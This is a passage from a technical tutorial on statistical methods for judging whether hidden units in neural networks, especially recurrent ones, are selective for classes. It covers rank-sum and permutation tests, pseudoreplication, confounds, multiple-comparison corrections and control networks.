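The rank-sum test, or Mann-Whitney test, uses only the order of the activations, not their values. It counts the pairs of sequences, one from each class, in which the class A sequence has the higher activation. This count is $U = \mathrm{AUC} \times N_A N_B$, so the test checks whether the AUC differs from 0.5. For the example unit, $U$ is about 24,450 out of 40,000 pairs. Chance would give 20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,156, so the unit lies 3.9 standard deviations above chance, close to the result from Welch's test.

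Researchers often choose the rank-sum test for skewed activations because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. *Michscan* (2025), which uses the test to check a neural network's integrity from its power consumption, lists the conditions it does have as independent observations, continuous data, and equal shape and spread. The last condition matters for conclusions about averages. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated pairs of skewed distributions with the same mean and median but standard deviations that differed by 10 per cent. With 1,000 values in each group, Welch's test gave a significant result in about 5 per cent of samples, as it should. The rank-sum test gave one in 99 per cent of samples from one family of distributions and 28 per cent from another.

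The rank-sum test correctly detected that the AUC differed from 0.5 (it was 0.56 in the first family and 0.52 in the second), although the means and medians did not differ. Fagerland recommends t-tests for large studies of means, and this advice also suits class means. A researcher who reports AUC has more reason to use the rank-sum test, although unequal spread can also distort its p-value. Zimmerman, in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, found that skewed distributions with unequal variances produce too many false positives in both Student's test and the rank-sum test, even when the groups are the same size.

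### The rank-sum test on labelled text

*Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (Das, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025) applies the rank-sum test to a network that sorts news articles into four topics. The network contains an LSTM, but the 64 units tested are in a dense layer after it, so they do not carry a state from word to word. For each unit, the researchers took the articles that activated it most and extracted typical terms, such as "software, code, internet". GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences that contained these concepts and 20 that did not. The researchers used half of the sentences to confirm the label and the other half to test it.

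In the test half, 25 units responded strongly to at least 80 per cent of their target sentences, and 23 of these had $p < 0.05$. Each test compared ten target sentences with ten others. With samples of that size, the z-score can be at most 3.78, and it reaches that value only when every target sentence activates the unit more than any of the other ten. Twenty of the 25 units have this score, which corresponds to an AUC of 1.

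But for 15 of those 20, perfect separation conflicts with other figures in the same table. Unit 1, for example, exceeded its activation threshold for 80 per cent of target sentences and 10 per cent of the others. This means one non-target sentence must have activated it more than two target sentences did, so the z-score should be lower. The percentages and the z-scores may come from different thresholds or different recordings.

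The two units that failed the test had z-scores of 1.51 and 1.81, which correspond to AUCs of 0.70 and 0.74. Das and colleagues conclude that these units encode their concept less consistently. But they still separate sentences better than the unit with the small gap, which has an AUC of only 0.61 and passes easily because it has 200 sequences in each class. With that many sentences, an AUC of 0.70 would have given a z-score of almost 7. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* notes that the rank-sum test's p-value always exceeds 0.05 when there are seven or fewer values in total.

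### Units that are nearly always on or off

Hidden units in recurrent networks often stay close to the limits of their range. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), a network with 20 recurrent units learned to recognise an artificial language using only four of them. These four took just two values, and the other 16 were almost inactive.

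Saturation has little effect on the accuracy of a t-test if the unit switches often. Suppose a unit is at 1 for 60 per cent of the sequences in class A and 50 per cent of those in class B, and at −1 otherwise. Its class means are 0.2 and 0, and with 200 sequences per class Welch's test gives $p = 0.04$. A chi-squared test on the counts of "on" and "off" gives the same result. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) applies a chi-squared test of this kind to a language model, comparing how often a unit is active and inactive for each of four grammatical categories.

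Rare switching is more of a problem. If a unit is at −1 for every sequence except five from class A, where it is at 1, Welch's test gives $p = 0.025$, and so does the rank-sum test with its usual correction for ties. But if the labels had nothing to do with the unit, all five exceptions would fall into the same class about 6 per cent of the time. Both tests overstate the evidence because their approximations are inaccurate with so few exceptions.

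Activations can also be skewed without being binary. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), a study of a feedforward image network, reports a unit with a median activation of 0 and a mean of 0.56 for images outside its preferred category. The unit's activation was 0 for at least half of those images, so the nonzero mean came from at most half of them. In a recurrent network, a tanh unit that is close to 1 for most sequences can be skewed the other way, with a tail of lower values.

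Averaging can also hide a difference in saturation. *Spatio-temporal Dynamics of Intrinsic Networks in Functional Magnetic Imaging Data* (2016) trained a recurrent network on brain scans of people falling asleep. Several hidden units stayed near −1 or 1 while the person was awake and moved towards 0 during sleep. If a unit spent equal time at each extreme while the person was awake, its mean would be about 0 in both states. The study therefore averaged absolute values and measured the spread, and found significant differences in both.

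### More than two classes

The sleep study used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests several class means at once. With $n$ sequences in each class, it computes

$$F = \frac{n \times \text{variance of the class means}}{\text{average variance within the classes}}$$

If all the population means are equal, $F$ is about 1. Adding a third class with a mean of 0.50 to the example gives class means of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, and the variance of these means is 0.0004. Then $F = 200 \times 0.0004 / 0.01 = 8$, and $p$ is about 0.0004. Like Student's t-test, ordinary ANOVA assumes equal spread in every class. Welch's correction has a version for several classes that doesn't assume this.

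The Kruskal-Wallis test is the rank version of ANOVA. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) uses it to compare groups of words for units in GPT2-XL, a language model without recurrence. A significant result from either test shows only that at least one class differs from another, so the researcher needs follow-up tests to find out which classes differ. *Statistical tuning of artificial neural network* (2024) skips the overall test and runs a rank-sum test on every pair of classes for every hidden unit. With ten classes, that is 45 tests per unit. At a threshold of 0.05, a unit that distinguishes none of the classes would produce about two significant pairs on average.

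### Shuffling the labels of whole sequences

A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution by using the recorded activations to work out what chance would produce. For one unit, the procedure is:

1. Reduce each sequence to one value with the chosen rule for time.
2. Compute the gap between the two class means.
3. Shuffle the class labels among the sequences, keeping the number of sequences in each class the same and leaving the activations alone.
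4. Compute the gap again with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example $B = 9{,}999$.
6. Count the shuffles, $k$, with a gap at least as large as the original in either direction. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

The extra 1 counts the original labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, for the version that goes through every arrangement, that counting the original labelling keeps the p-value above zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. The example unit would come close to that minimum, because shuffled labels give gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.01 and only about one shuffle in 10,000 would reach 0.04. The unit with five exceptions would correctly get a p-value of about 0.06.

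The test requires exchangeability, which means that if the class makes no difference to the unit, every assignment of the labels to the sequences must be equally likely. The shuffled pairs $(A_i, Y_{\sigma(i)})$ must then have the same joint distribution as the original pairs $(A_i, Y_i)$, where $A_i$ are the values and $Y_i$ the labels, in the notation of *Monte Carlo testing* (2026). Unequal spread can violate this condition even when the means are equal, particularly if one class is much larger than the other. Using Welch's $t$ instead of the raw gap in steps 2 and 4 largely solves this problem.

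Step 3 has to shuffle labels between whole sequences, so that all time steps in a sequence share the same label. If each time step got its own shuffled label, the shuffled gaps would be much too small, and an ordinary unit would look exceptional.

### How sample size affects the p-value

When both classes have $n$ sequences and equal spread, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, so $t$ depends on the number of sequences as well as on how well the unit separates the classes. The table shows the effect of changing $n$ for the example unit while its class means and standard deviation stay the same.

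| Sequences per class | $t$ | p-value | $d$ | 95% confidence interval for $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.4 | −0.23 to 1.03 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 12.6 | About $10^{-35}$ | 0.4 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| 20,000 | 40 | Below $10^{-300}$ | 0.4 | 0.38 to 0.42 |

Collecting a hundred times as many sequences raises $t$ from 4.0 to 40, but the unit is no more selective, and its AUC is 0.61 in every row. A p-value can't measure how important a unit is, because with enough sequences any real difference, however slight, can produce an arbitrarily small one. With 20,000 sequences per class, a unit with a $d$ of 0.04 would also reach $t = 4.0$, although its AUC would be only 0.51. This is why Magnuson and colleagues used a fixed gap for their speech network instead of a significance test.

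A confidence interval for $d$ includes both the size of the difference and the uncertainty about it. For roughly normal activations, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{N_A + N_B}{N_A N_B} + \frac{d^2}{2(N_A + N_B)}}$$

With 200 sequences in each class and $d = 0.4$, the standard error of $d$ is 0.101, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.101, or about 0.20 to 0.60. If a unit's activations are skewed or saturated, the researcher can instead resample whole sequences with replacement within each class, recompute $d$ each time and use the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

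Suppose a researcher has decided in advance to ignore units with a $d$ below 0.3. With 200 sequences per class, the interval of 0.20 to 0.60 includes 0.3, so the researcher can't tell whether to ignore the unit, even though the p-value is tiny. With 20,000, the interval lies entirely above 0.3. The unit with a $d$ of 0.04 would have an interval of 0.02 to 0.06, so the researcher could confidently ignore it despite its p-value of less than 0.0001.

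### Why time steps don't count as separate samples

A class of 200 sequences with 50 steps each provides 10,000 activations for every unit. A t-test on all of them would wrongly assume they are independent, since each hidden state depends on the one before it in the sequence. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating dependent measurements as independent, including measurements correlated in time. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found it in 12 per cent of papers and suspected it in another 36 per cent.

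Medical researchers face the same problem when they sample many patients from each clinic. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the standard correction, the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2 + s_w^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of measurements per group, $s_c^2$ is the variance between group means and $s_w^2$ is the variance within groups. For activations, each sequence is a group. With 50 steps per sequence and $\rho = 0.5$, $D$ is 25.5, so the 10,000 activations carry as much information about the mean as $10{,}000 / 25.5 \approx 390$ independent ones. Treating them all as independent makes $t$ five times too large. A unit with no real difference between the classes would then appear significant at the 5 per cent level about 70 per cent of the time.

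Longer sequences hardly help, since doubling their length to 100 steps would raise the effective number of activations only from 392 to 396. Doubling the number of sequences would raise it to 784. If the correlation were 1, every step in a sequence would have the same activation, and the 10,000 activations would be equivalent to only 200 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to average each sequence first and run the test on the 200 averages. This loses nothing when the sequences have equal lengths. When $\rho = 0.5$, the variance of the averages is 51 per cent of that of single activations, so 200 averages are as informative as 392 independent activations. Averaging also works when nearby steps are more alike than distant ones, as they usually are in a recurrent network. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 at one step apart, 0.64 at two, and keeps falling by the same factor, a sequence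 of 50 steps is about as informative as six independent values.

The same data can give very different standard errors and $p$-values depending on the analysis. In *Analyzing Clustered Data*, Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016) compared brain cell size between mice that received fatty acids and mice that received only a control fluid, measuring many cells in each mouse. Treating every cell as independent gave a standard error of 1.90 and $p = 0.099$. A mixed-effect model, which includes a separate random shift for each mouse, gave a standard error of 5.04 and $p = 0.756$.

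Moen and colleagues criticise simple averages per mouse because some averages come from more cells and are more precise. This objection is weaker when time steps are highly correlated. With $\rho = 0.5$, the average of a 90-step sequence has a variance only 8 per cent lower than that of a 10-step sequence, so weighting the two equally is better than giving the longer one nine times the weight.

Whole sequences can be related too, especially if researchers generate them from templates. In a reading-comprehension test that Miller reports, many questions share a passage, and accounting for this raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. Suppose the 200 sequences in each class of the running example came from 20 templates, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.3 within each template. The design effect would be 3.7, and $t$ would fall from 4.0 to 2.1, which is barely significant.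 The permutation test should then shuffle the labels of whole templates.

### Classes that differ in length, position or word frequency

More data can't remove a confound, which is a difference between the classes other than the one the researcher is studying. Suppose a unit's final activation depends only on word count, and is 0.46 after a 30-word review and 0.54 after a 70-word review. If positive reviews tend to be longer, the class means will differ.

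| Length | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Mean activation, positive | Mean activation, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 50 | 150 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 70 words | 150 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All | 200 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The overall gap is again 0.04, and an ordinary permutation test would find it highly significant, even though there is no gap at either length. Shuffling labels only among reviews of similar length fixes this, because each shuffled data set still has 150 long positive reviews and 50 long negative ones. Every shuffle then also produces a gap of 0.04, so the original gap is no longer significant. *A permutation approach for ranking of multivariate populations* (2013) describes this restriction for confounds such as age and sex. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (2019) gives a procedure that shuffles separately within each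 value of an attribute. The groups, or strata, have to be narrow enough that length no longer differs between the classes inside them.

Matched pairs remove a confound such as position in the sentence. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.01 with every word, and verbs come four words later than nouns on average. Its mean will then be 0.04 higher for verbs, even if it doesn't respond to word class. A researcher can avoid this by pairing each verb with a noun at the same position in another sentence and testing the differences within pairs. The test can be a paired t-test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test (its rank-based counterpart), or a permutation test that randomly swaps the labels within each pair.

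Pairing can also make a test more sensitive. If the paired sequences shared most of their words and the example unit's activations therefore had a correlation of 0.75 within pairs, the standard error of the gap would fall from 0.01 to 0.005 and $t$ would rise from 4.0 to 8.0. The researcher should still calculate $d$ by dividing the gap by the standard deviation within each class. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences would give 0.57 instead of 0.4, although the unit separates the classes no better.

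Regression suits confounds that vary continuously, such as word frequency. The researcher fits

$$s_n = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{class}_n + \beta_2\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency}_n) + e_n$$

where $\text{class}_n$ is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, and $e_n$ is the part that the formula leaves unexplained. If the unit responds only to frequency, rising by 0.04 for each tenfold increase, and class A words are ten times as common on average, the raw gap is 0.04 but $\beta_1$ is close to 0.

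This works only if the classes overlap in frequency. When class and log frequency have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of $\beta_1$ is 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem mainly by balancing their test words. They tested an LSTM with 128 hidden units on 1,200 items, 100 in each of 12 conditions that combined real or invented words, short or long ones, simple or complex ones and, for real words, common or rare ones. The 600 short items therefore have the same mix of the other features as the 600 long ones. But invented words have no natural frequency, and setting it to zero made frequency so strongly correlated with whether a word was real that Dager and colleagues left frequency out of their analysis of what predicted the network's errors.

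The effect of word frequency may also not be linear. If a unit responds strongly to very rare words and equally weakly to all others, the formula above will leave some of the frequency effect unexplained, and $\beta_1$ may absorb it. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* uses a more flexible method to separate the contribution of some units from that of the rest of their layer, and the same method can control for confounds. The researcher predicts both the class label and the unit's activation from the confounds, using any suitable regression, and tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The method still depends on both predictions being accurate.

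Adjusting for a supposed confound can remove a meaningful difference if the confound is part of what distinguishes the classes. Negative reviews contain the word "terrible" more often than positive ones, and responding to such words is one way to detect sentiment. If the researcher matched the reviews on that word, a unit that responds to it would lose its class difference. Even the unit that counts words could help the network classify reviews if positive reviews in the training data were usually longer.

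## Whether the selective units found among hundreds are real

The example unit's p-value of about 0.00008 is strong evidence if the researcher picked that unit before looking at any activations. More often, researchers test every hidden unit and report the ones that stand out. The English and French language models that track number and gender have 1,300 hidden units each. If none of these units distinguished two classes, about 65 would still have p-values below 0.05, and about 13 would have p-values below 0.01. If the units also varied independently, the chance that at least one had a p-value as low as the example unit's would be roughly one in ten.

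Units in a recurrent network are usually correlated, so false positives tend to occur together. If all 1,300 units were copies of one another, testing at the 0.05 level would give 1,300 false positives in one sample of sequences out of 20 and none in the other 19, so the average would still be 65.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with a randomly weighted BERT, a non-recurrent language model. Across 300 film-review sentences, several combinations of its averaged activations correlated with sentiment at $p < 0.05$. According to the paper, none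 of these correlations is likely to survive a correction for the number of tests.

The number of tests grows even faster when researchers look for many features at once. *DeepBase* describes an early system for screening recurrent units. The user supplies functions that label every character or word, for example with 1 inside the keyword SELECT and 0 elsewhere. The system then scores each unit against each label by correlation, difference of means or another measure. In speed tests on LSTMs that complete database queries, it computed up to 194,560 scores. In a screen of that size, testing each pair at the 0.05 significance level would give almost 10,000 false positives if no unit tracked any label.

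DeepBase warns about false positives and offers a check based on changing the input. If a unit seems to respond to conjunctions, the user replaces "and" with "or" in some sentences and with "chicken" in others. The activation of a real conjunction unit should change much more with "chicken" than with "or". A chance correlation is unlikely to pass this check, but a unit that responds to ungrammatical text might.

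### Correcting for the number of units

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,300 units, the threshold becomes $0.05/1{,}300$, or about 0.00004. The example unit's p-value is twice that, so the unit is not significant after correction. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 per cent, where that rate is the chance of wrongly declaring even one unit selective.

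The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the units declared selective. *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* sets out the steps. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate. All units up to that rank count as selective, including any that missed their own limit along the way. With 1,300 units and a target of 5 per cent, the limit is 0.00004 for the smallest p-value, 0.00012 for the third smallest and 0.004 for the hundredth. The example unit would therefore pass if two other units had smaller p-values, although nothing about the unit itself would have changed.

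To illustrate each rule's tradeoffs, suppose that 100 of the 1,300 units have a true $d$ of 0.4 and the other 1,200 have no difference. With 200 sequences per class and independent units, the average results would be as follows.

| Rule | Largest p-value accepted | Real units found (of 100) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.05 | 0.05 | 98 | 60 |
| No correction, 0.01 | 0.01 | 92 | 12 |
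| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | About 0.003 | 85 | 4 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.00004 | 44 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni misses more than half of the real units, but it suits a claim about one particular unit, where a single false positive would be embarrassing. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for listing candidate units to remove from the network later, as long as the researcher remembers that a few are probably false positives and that the procedure can't identify which.

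The false discovery rate is easy to misread. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* gives an example of 1,000 tests "under the null" in which Benjamini-Hochberg might allow about 200 detections with 10 false positives. That result requires about 190 real effects, so the tests cannot all be under the null. If they were, every detection would be false, and the procedure would produce one or more detections only about 5 per cent of the time.

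Correlation between units can also invalidate the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, which holds when the tests are independent or, as *Three-dimensional cardiovascular imaging-genetics* points out, when their dependence satisfies a particular technical condition. A researcher who doubts that this condition holds can use the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which divides every limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For 1,300 units that sum is about 7.7, so the example unit would need roughly 15 units ahead of it in the list instead of two.

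A permutation test on the largest difference handles correlations more directly. It shuffles the labels of whole sequences, as the test for one unit does, but applies each shuffle to all 1,300 units at once and keeps only the largest $d$ in either direction. Many shuffles together show how large this maximum tends to be by chance. A unit's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the original labelling as one, in which the largest $d$ was at least as large as that unit's. This controls the family-wise error rate because, as *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* explains, at least one result exceeds a threshold exactly when the largest one does.

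The test should use $d$ or $t$ instead of the raw mean difference. When the labels are shuffled, a unit with a standard deviation of 0.5 produces mean differences five times as large as a unit with 0.1, so the most variable units would set the threshold for all the others.

Each shuffle assigns the same labels to every unit and leaves the activations unchanged, which preserves the correlations between units. Brain researchers likewise shuffle whole images, as in *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*. For 1,300 independent units with 200 sequences per class, the threshold for $d$ would be about 0.42, practically the same as Bonferroni's, and the example unit would just miss it with 0.40. If the units were correlated enough to behave like 100 independent ones, the threshold would fall to about 0.35 and the unit would pass. This difference could matter a good deal in practice, since the hidden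 states in the sentiment LSTMs of Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied mostly along two or three dimensions.

The test also needs fewer shuffles than a Bonferroni correction. With 9,999 shuffles, a single unit's p-value can't go below 0.0001, so no unit could reach the Bonferroni limit. Reaching it would take at least 25,999 shuffles, whereas 999 are enough to test the largest difference at 0.05.

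### The best unit looks better than it is

Corrections deal with whether a unit differs between the classes at all, but the size of the difference can also be misleading. If a researcher ranks all the units by $d$ and reports the top one, its $d$ will usually be too high, because chance in the choice of sequences helped it reach the top. The table shows the typical largest $d$ among 1,300 independent units with no true difference.

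| Sequences per class | Largest $d$, in either direction | Corresponding AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Even if none of 1,300 units could distinguish the classes, the best of them would, by chance, look almost as selective as the example unit when measured on 200 sequences per class. With only 20 sequences per class, the best would look like a fairly good detector.

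The same bias affects real units. In the earlier example, all 100 real units had a true $d$ of 0.4, but those that pass the Bonferroni limit would show an average of 0.49. A stricter threshold increases this exaggeration because passing it depends more on chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in brain imaging, where analyses that were not independent of each other produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

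A researcher can correct for selecting the best of many units by choosing units on one half of the sequences and measuring them on the other. With 100 sequences per class in each half, the best of 1,300 null units would have a $d$ of about 0.5 in the first half. In the second half, its $d$ would average 0, with a standard error of 0.14. Related sequences, such as those from one template, have to stay in the same half.

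Splitting the data also reduces the number of tests to correct for. If the researcher carries one unit forward, the second half needs only a single test at 0.05, which a unit with a true $d$ of 0.4 would pass about 80 per cent of the time. With ten units carried forward, the Bonferroni limit is 0.005 and the same unit would pass about half the time. However, the unit might not be selected in the first half, because in a half-sized sample it would outrank the best of 1,300 null units only about a quarter of the time. Swapping the halves and repeating the analysis recovers some of the lost data, but it's usually easier to run more labelled sequences through the network.

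Researchers should also use the first half to make every other choice that depends on the results. A researcher who tries five rules for combining time steps and keeps the one with the most impressive results has run 6,500 tests, not 1,300. Choosing the layer, the time step or the measure in the same way adds more tests.

### Testing groups before single units

Any search for one responsible unit has trouble when two units carry the same information. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (October 2026) proposes testing groups of units first to deal with this. The method was developed for convolutional networks that read DNA, but it needs only one score per unit for each input. In a recurrent network, the value from the rule for time could be that score.

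The method gives each unit one of two scores. The first is its highest activation anywhere in the input. The second is its relevance, which the researcher finds by tracing a prediction backwards through the network and crediting each unit with its share. On one sample of inputs, a clustering program joins the units with the most strongly correlated scores and then joins the resulting groups, until the whole layer forms a tree. On a separate sample, the researcher tests the whole layer, then its two main branches, and continues down a branch only while the tests remain significant. For a group of $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$, the rule is

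$$p_C \times \frac{M}{|C|} \le 0.05$$

In a layer of 1,300 units, the limit would be 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.005 for a group of 130 and 0.00004 for a single unit. The chance of any false finding in the tree is at most 5 per cent, provided each group's test gives a valid p-value.

Each test checks whether a group of units carries information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer carries. This is a harder requirement than a difference between class means. If two units are exact copies, neither adds anything to the other, so both fail individually, but the pair can pass. A unit with a large $d$ could also fail if the other units together hold its information.

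The researchers tested the method on simulated networks with 32 units, 16 of which detected patterns that affected the target. Over 200 repetitions, the rate of false findings stayed close to 5 per cent in every scenario. Power rose with the amount of data and approached 100 per cent for samples of 2,000 or more in the basic scenario. When the relevant units came in pairs with a correlation of 0.9, the method found almost every pair even in small samples, but it needed at least 2,000 inputs to identify single units reliably.

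Testing each unit separately with a Bonferroni correction did badly when irrelevant units were correlated with relevant ones. In large samples it almost always picked at least one irrelevant unit. The tests correctly detected that these units varied with the target, and the picks counted as errors only because the simulation defined relevant units as those with information about the target that no other unit supplied. Ranking units by their average score also did badly, but that ranking ignored the target, so we can infer little from it about rankings by $d$.

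In a real network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types, the method used relevance scores to select 112 of 352 units in five layers. It guaranteed a false discovery rate of at most 2.5 per cent for all the layers together. Many of the selected first-layer units matched known DNA patterns with a role in the corresponding cell type, although the network had not received these patterns as labels.

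The method would be difficult to apply to 1,300 recurrent units and 400 sequences. To test one unit, the researcher has to predict its score from the other 1,299, and the p-values are valid only if these predictions are accurate enough.

### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and new seeds

A unit can pass all these tests without having learned anything, because random weights can produce different activations for classes that differ in vocabulary. If a unit's starting weights happen to make it respond to "terrible", its class means will differ in any new sample of reviews, and a test with shuffled labels will correctly rule out chance.

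An untrained control detects such cases. As in comparisons between seeds, the researcher compares the networks' largest $d$ instead of matching individual units. If the trained network's largest $d$ is 1.5 and 30 of 100 untrained networks reach at least that value on the same sequences, the p-value is $(30+1)/(100+1)$, or 0.31. If none do, it is about 0.01. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 untrained networks, with which the smallest possible value is 1/21. The untrained networks' weights need to be the same size as the trained network's were before training, because Martin found that larger starting weights produce more selective units before any training.

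*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this kind of test to BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 sets of random weights. Classifiers trained on each layer's averaged activations predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but the trained network was not significantly better than the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, the trained network was significantly better only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already available from the words themselves, before the later layers process them.

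*DeepBase* compared a trained recurrent network for English-to-German translation with an untrained one. Each read the English sentence with two LSTM layers of 500 units. Only the trained network had individual units that correlated strongly with features such as punctuation or sentence length. A classifier using all 1,000 units could detect full stops in both networks, but it detected verbs and noun phrases far better in the trained one. This is direct evidence that training can make single recurrent units selective, and that information spread over many units can exist without training. However, the comparison included only one untrained network, so it does not show how much such networks vary.

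The trained network may still use a unit that fails the untrained control. Random initial weights may have made the unit respond to "terrible", and training may then have given it a large readout weight because the response was useful.

Retraining the network from other random seeds tests whether the unit is an accident of one training run. Sukumaran and colleagues found a few critical gender units in all eight of their French models, which makes an accident unlikely. But eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30 per cent in future runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Retraining also can't expose a confound such as review length, since every retrained network may develop a unit that counts words.

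Another control listed in the same paper is to rotate the activations at random, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation preserves the information in the hidden state but removes any special role for single units. Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron should be more selective than any of these mixtures, because a rotation would spread its signal over all 4,096 of them. If a network's best unit is no more selective than the best random mixture, its selectivity is not evidence that the network stores the class in single units.

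### Number units before and after training

Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, followed individual units through training. Their network has four layers modelled on areas of the visual brain. The layers have recurrent connections, but they process the same still image several times rather than a sequence. The network had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. The researchers then trained it to classify images by the number of dots they contained, from one to nine, and its accuracy rose from 13.1 to 99.6 per cent.

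Each unit was classified with an analysis of variance at $p < 0.01$. A unit was number-sensitive if its mean activation differed between the nine numbers, and its preferred number was the one with the highest mean. A stricter category also required that the unit's activation did not differ significantly between eight kinds of image, which varied in features such as dot size and total area. The last layer, named IPS after a brain region, has about 25,000 units.

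| Units in the last layer | Share of the layer before number training | Kept their number | Switched to another | No longer qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All number-sensitive units | 97% | 13.6% | 86% | 0% |
| Sensitive to number only | 6% | 2.9% | 17% | 80% |

Chance can't explain the 97 per cent, because a threshold of 0.01 would produce only about 250 false positives in a layer of this size. But the differences between class means may have been tiny. The test set contained 800 images of each number. If the analysis of variance included them all, a unit would pass even if the standard deviation of its nine class means was only about 6 per cent of the spread within a class. The network could barely count before number training, even though almost every unit in the layer was already number-sensitive.

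Mistry and colleagues conclude that number training reorganises the units, and the table supports this. Only 13.6 per cent of units kept their preferred number, close to the 11 per cent expected if new preferences were distributed at random among the nine numbers. The 80 per cent in the second row is less dramatic than it looks, because no unit in the last layer was insensitive to number after training. The units that no longer qualified must therefore have become sensitive to the kind of image as well.

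The units also became more selective. For each unit, the researchers computed how often an image with its preferred number activated it more than an image with another number. This is the AUC without the half credit for ties. In the last layer, the average for units sensitive only to number rose from 0.327 to 0.733. The initial average is below 0.5 even though images with the preferred number produced the highest mean activation, probably because both images in many pairs left the unit at zero, which is a tie.

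To find out whether the early number units still mattered, the researchers took the last-layer units that had kept their preferred number and disconnected them from the output. Accuracy stayed at 99.7 per cent. When they kept only those units connected, accuracy fell to 25 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Under the strict definition, the units that kept their number made up only about 0.2 per cent of the layer, so it is not surprising that the network could do without them. Under the broader definition they made up about 13 per cent, and removing them did no visible harm either.

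The ablations support only the conclusion that the network no longer needed the units whose preference predated number training. Mistry and colleagues see their results as strong evidence against the localist view, but they did not separately remove the units that became selective during number training, which a localist would expect the network to rely on. The main patterns held when they repeated the analysis after a single pass through the training data and with two other training methods, but these checks do not replace retraining from several random seeds.

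## How small differences can add up to a signal the network uses

How much a difference between a unit's class means affects the network's output depends on the unit's outgoing weights and on what the other units do at the same time. Even a very small difference can have a large effect, and a difference can be real without affecting the output much.

### From a mean difference to the output

A network that chooses between two classes computes a score for each and picks the higher one. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activations, so the gap between the scores is also a weighted sum:

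$$g = \text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Here $w_i$ is unit $i$'s readout weight for the gap (its weight into score A minus its weight into score B) and $b$ is a constant. Averaging over the sequences in each class gives

$$\bar g_A - \bar g_B = \sum_i w_i\,(\mu_{i,A} - \mu_{i,B})$$

A unit's direct contribution is therefore its readout weight times its mean difference.

| Mean difference | Readout weight | Direct contribution |
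|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The unit with the small gap contributes 33 times as much as the unit with the large one. If the network converts the score gap into a probability with the usual logistic function, a contribution of 0.20 moves the probability of class A from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent. That is still a small change, but a hundred units contributing 0.02 each would move it from 27 to 73 per cent.

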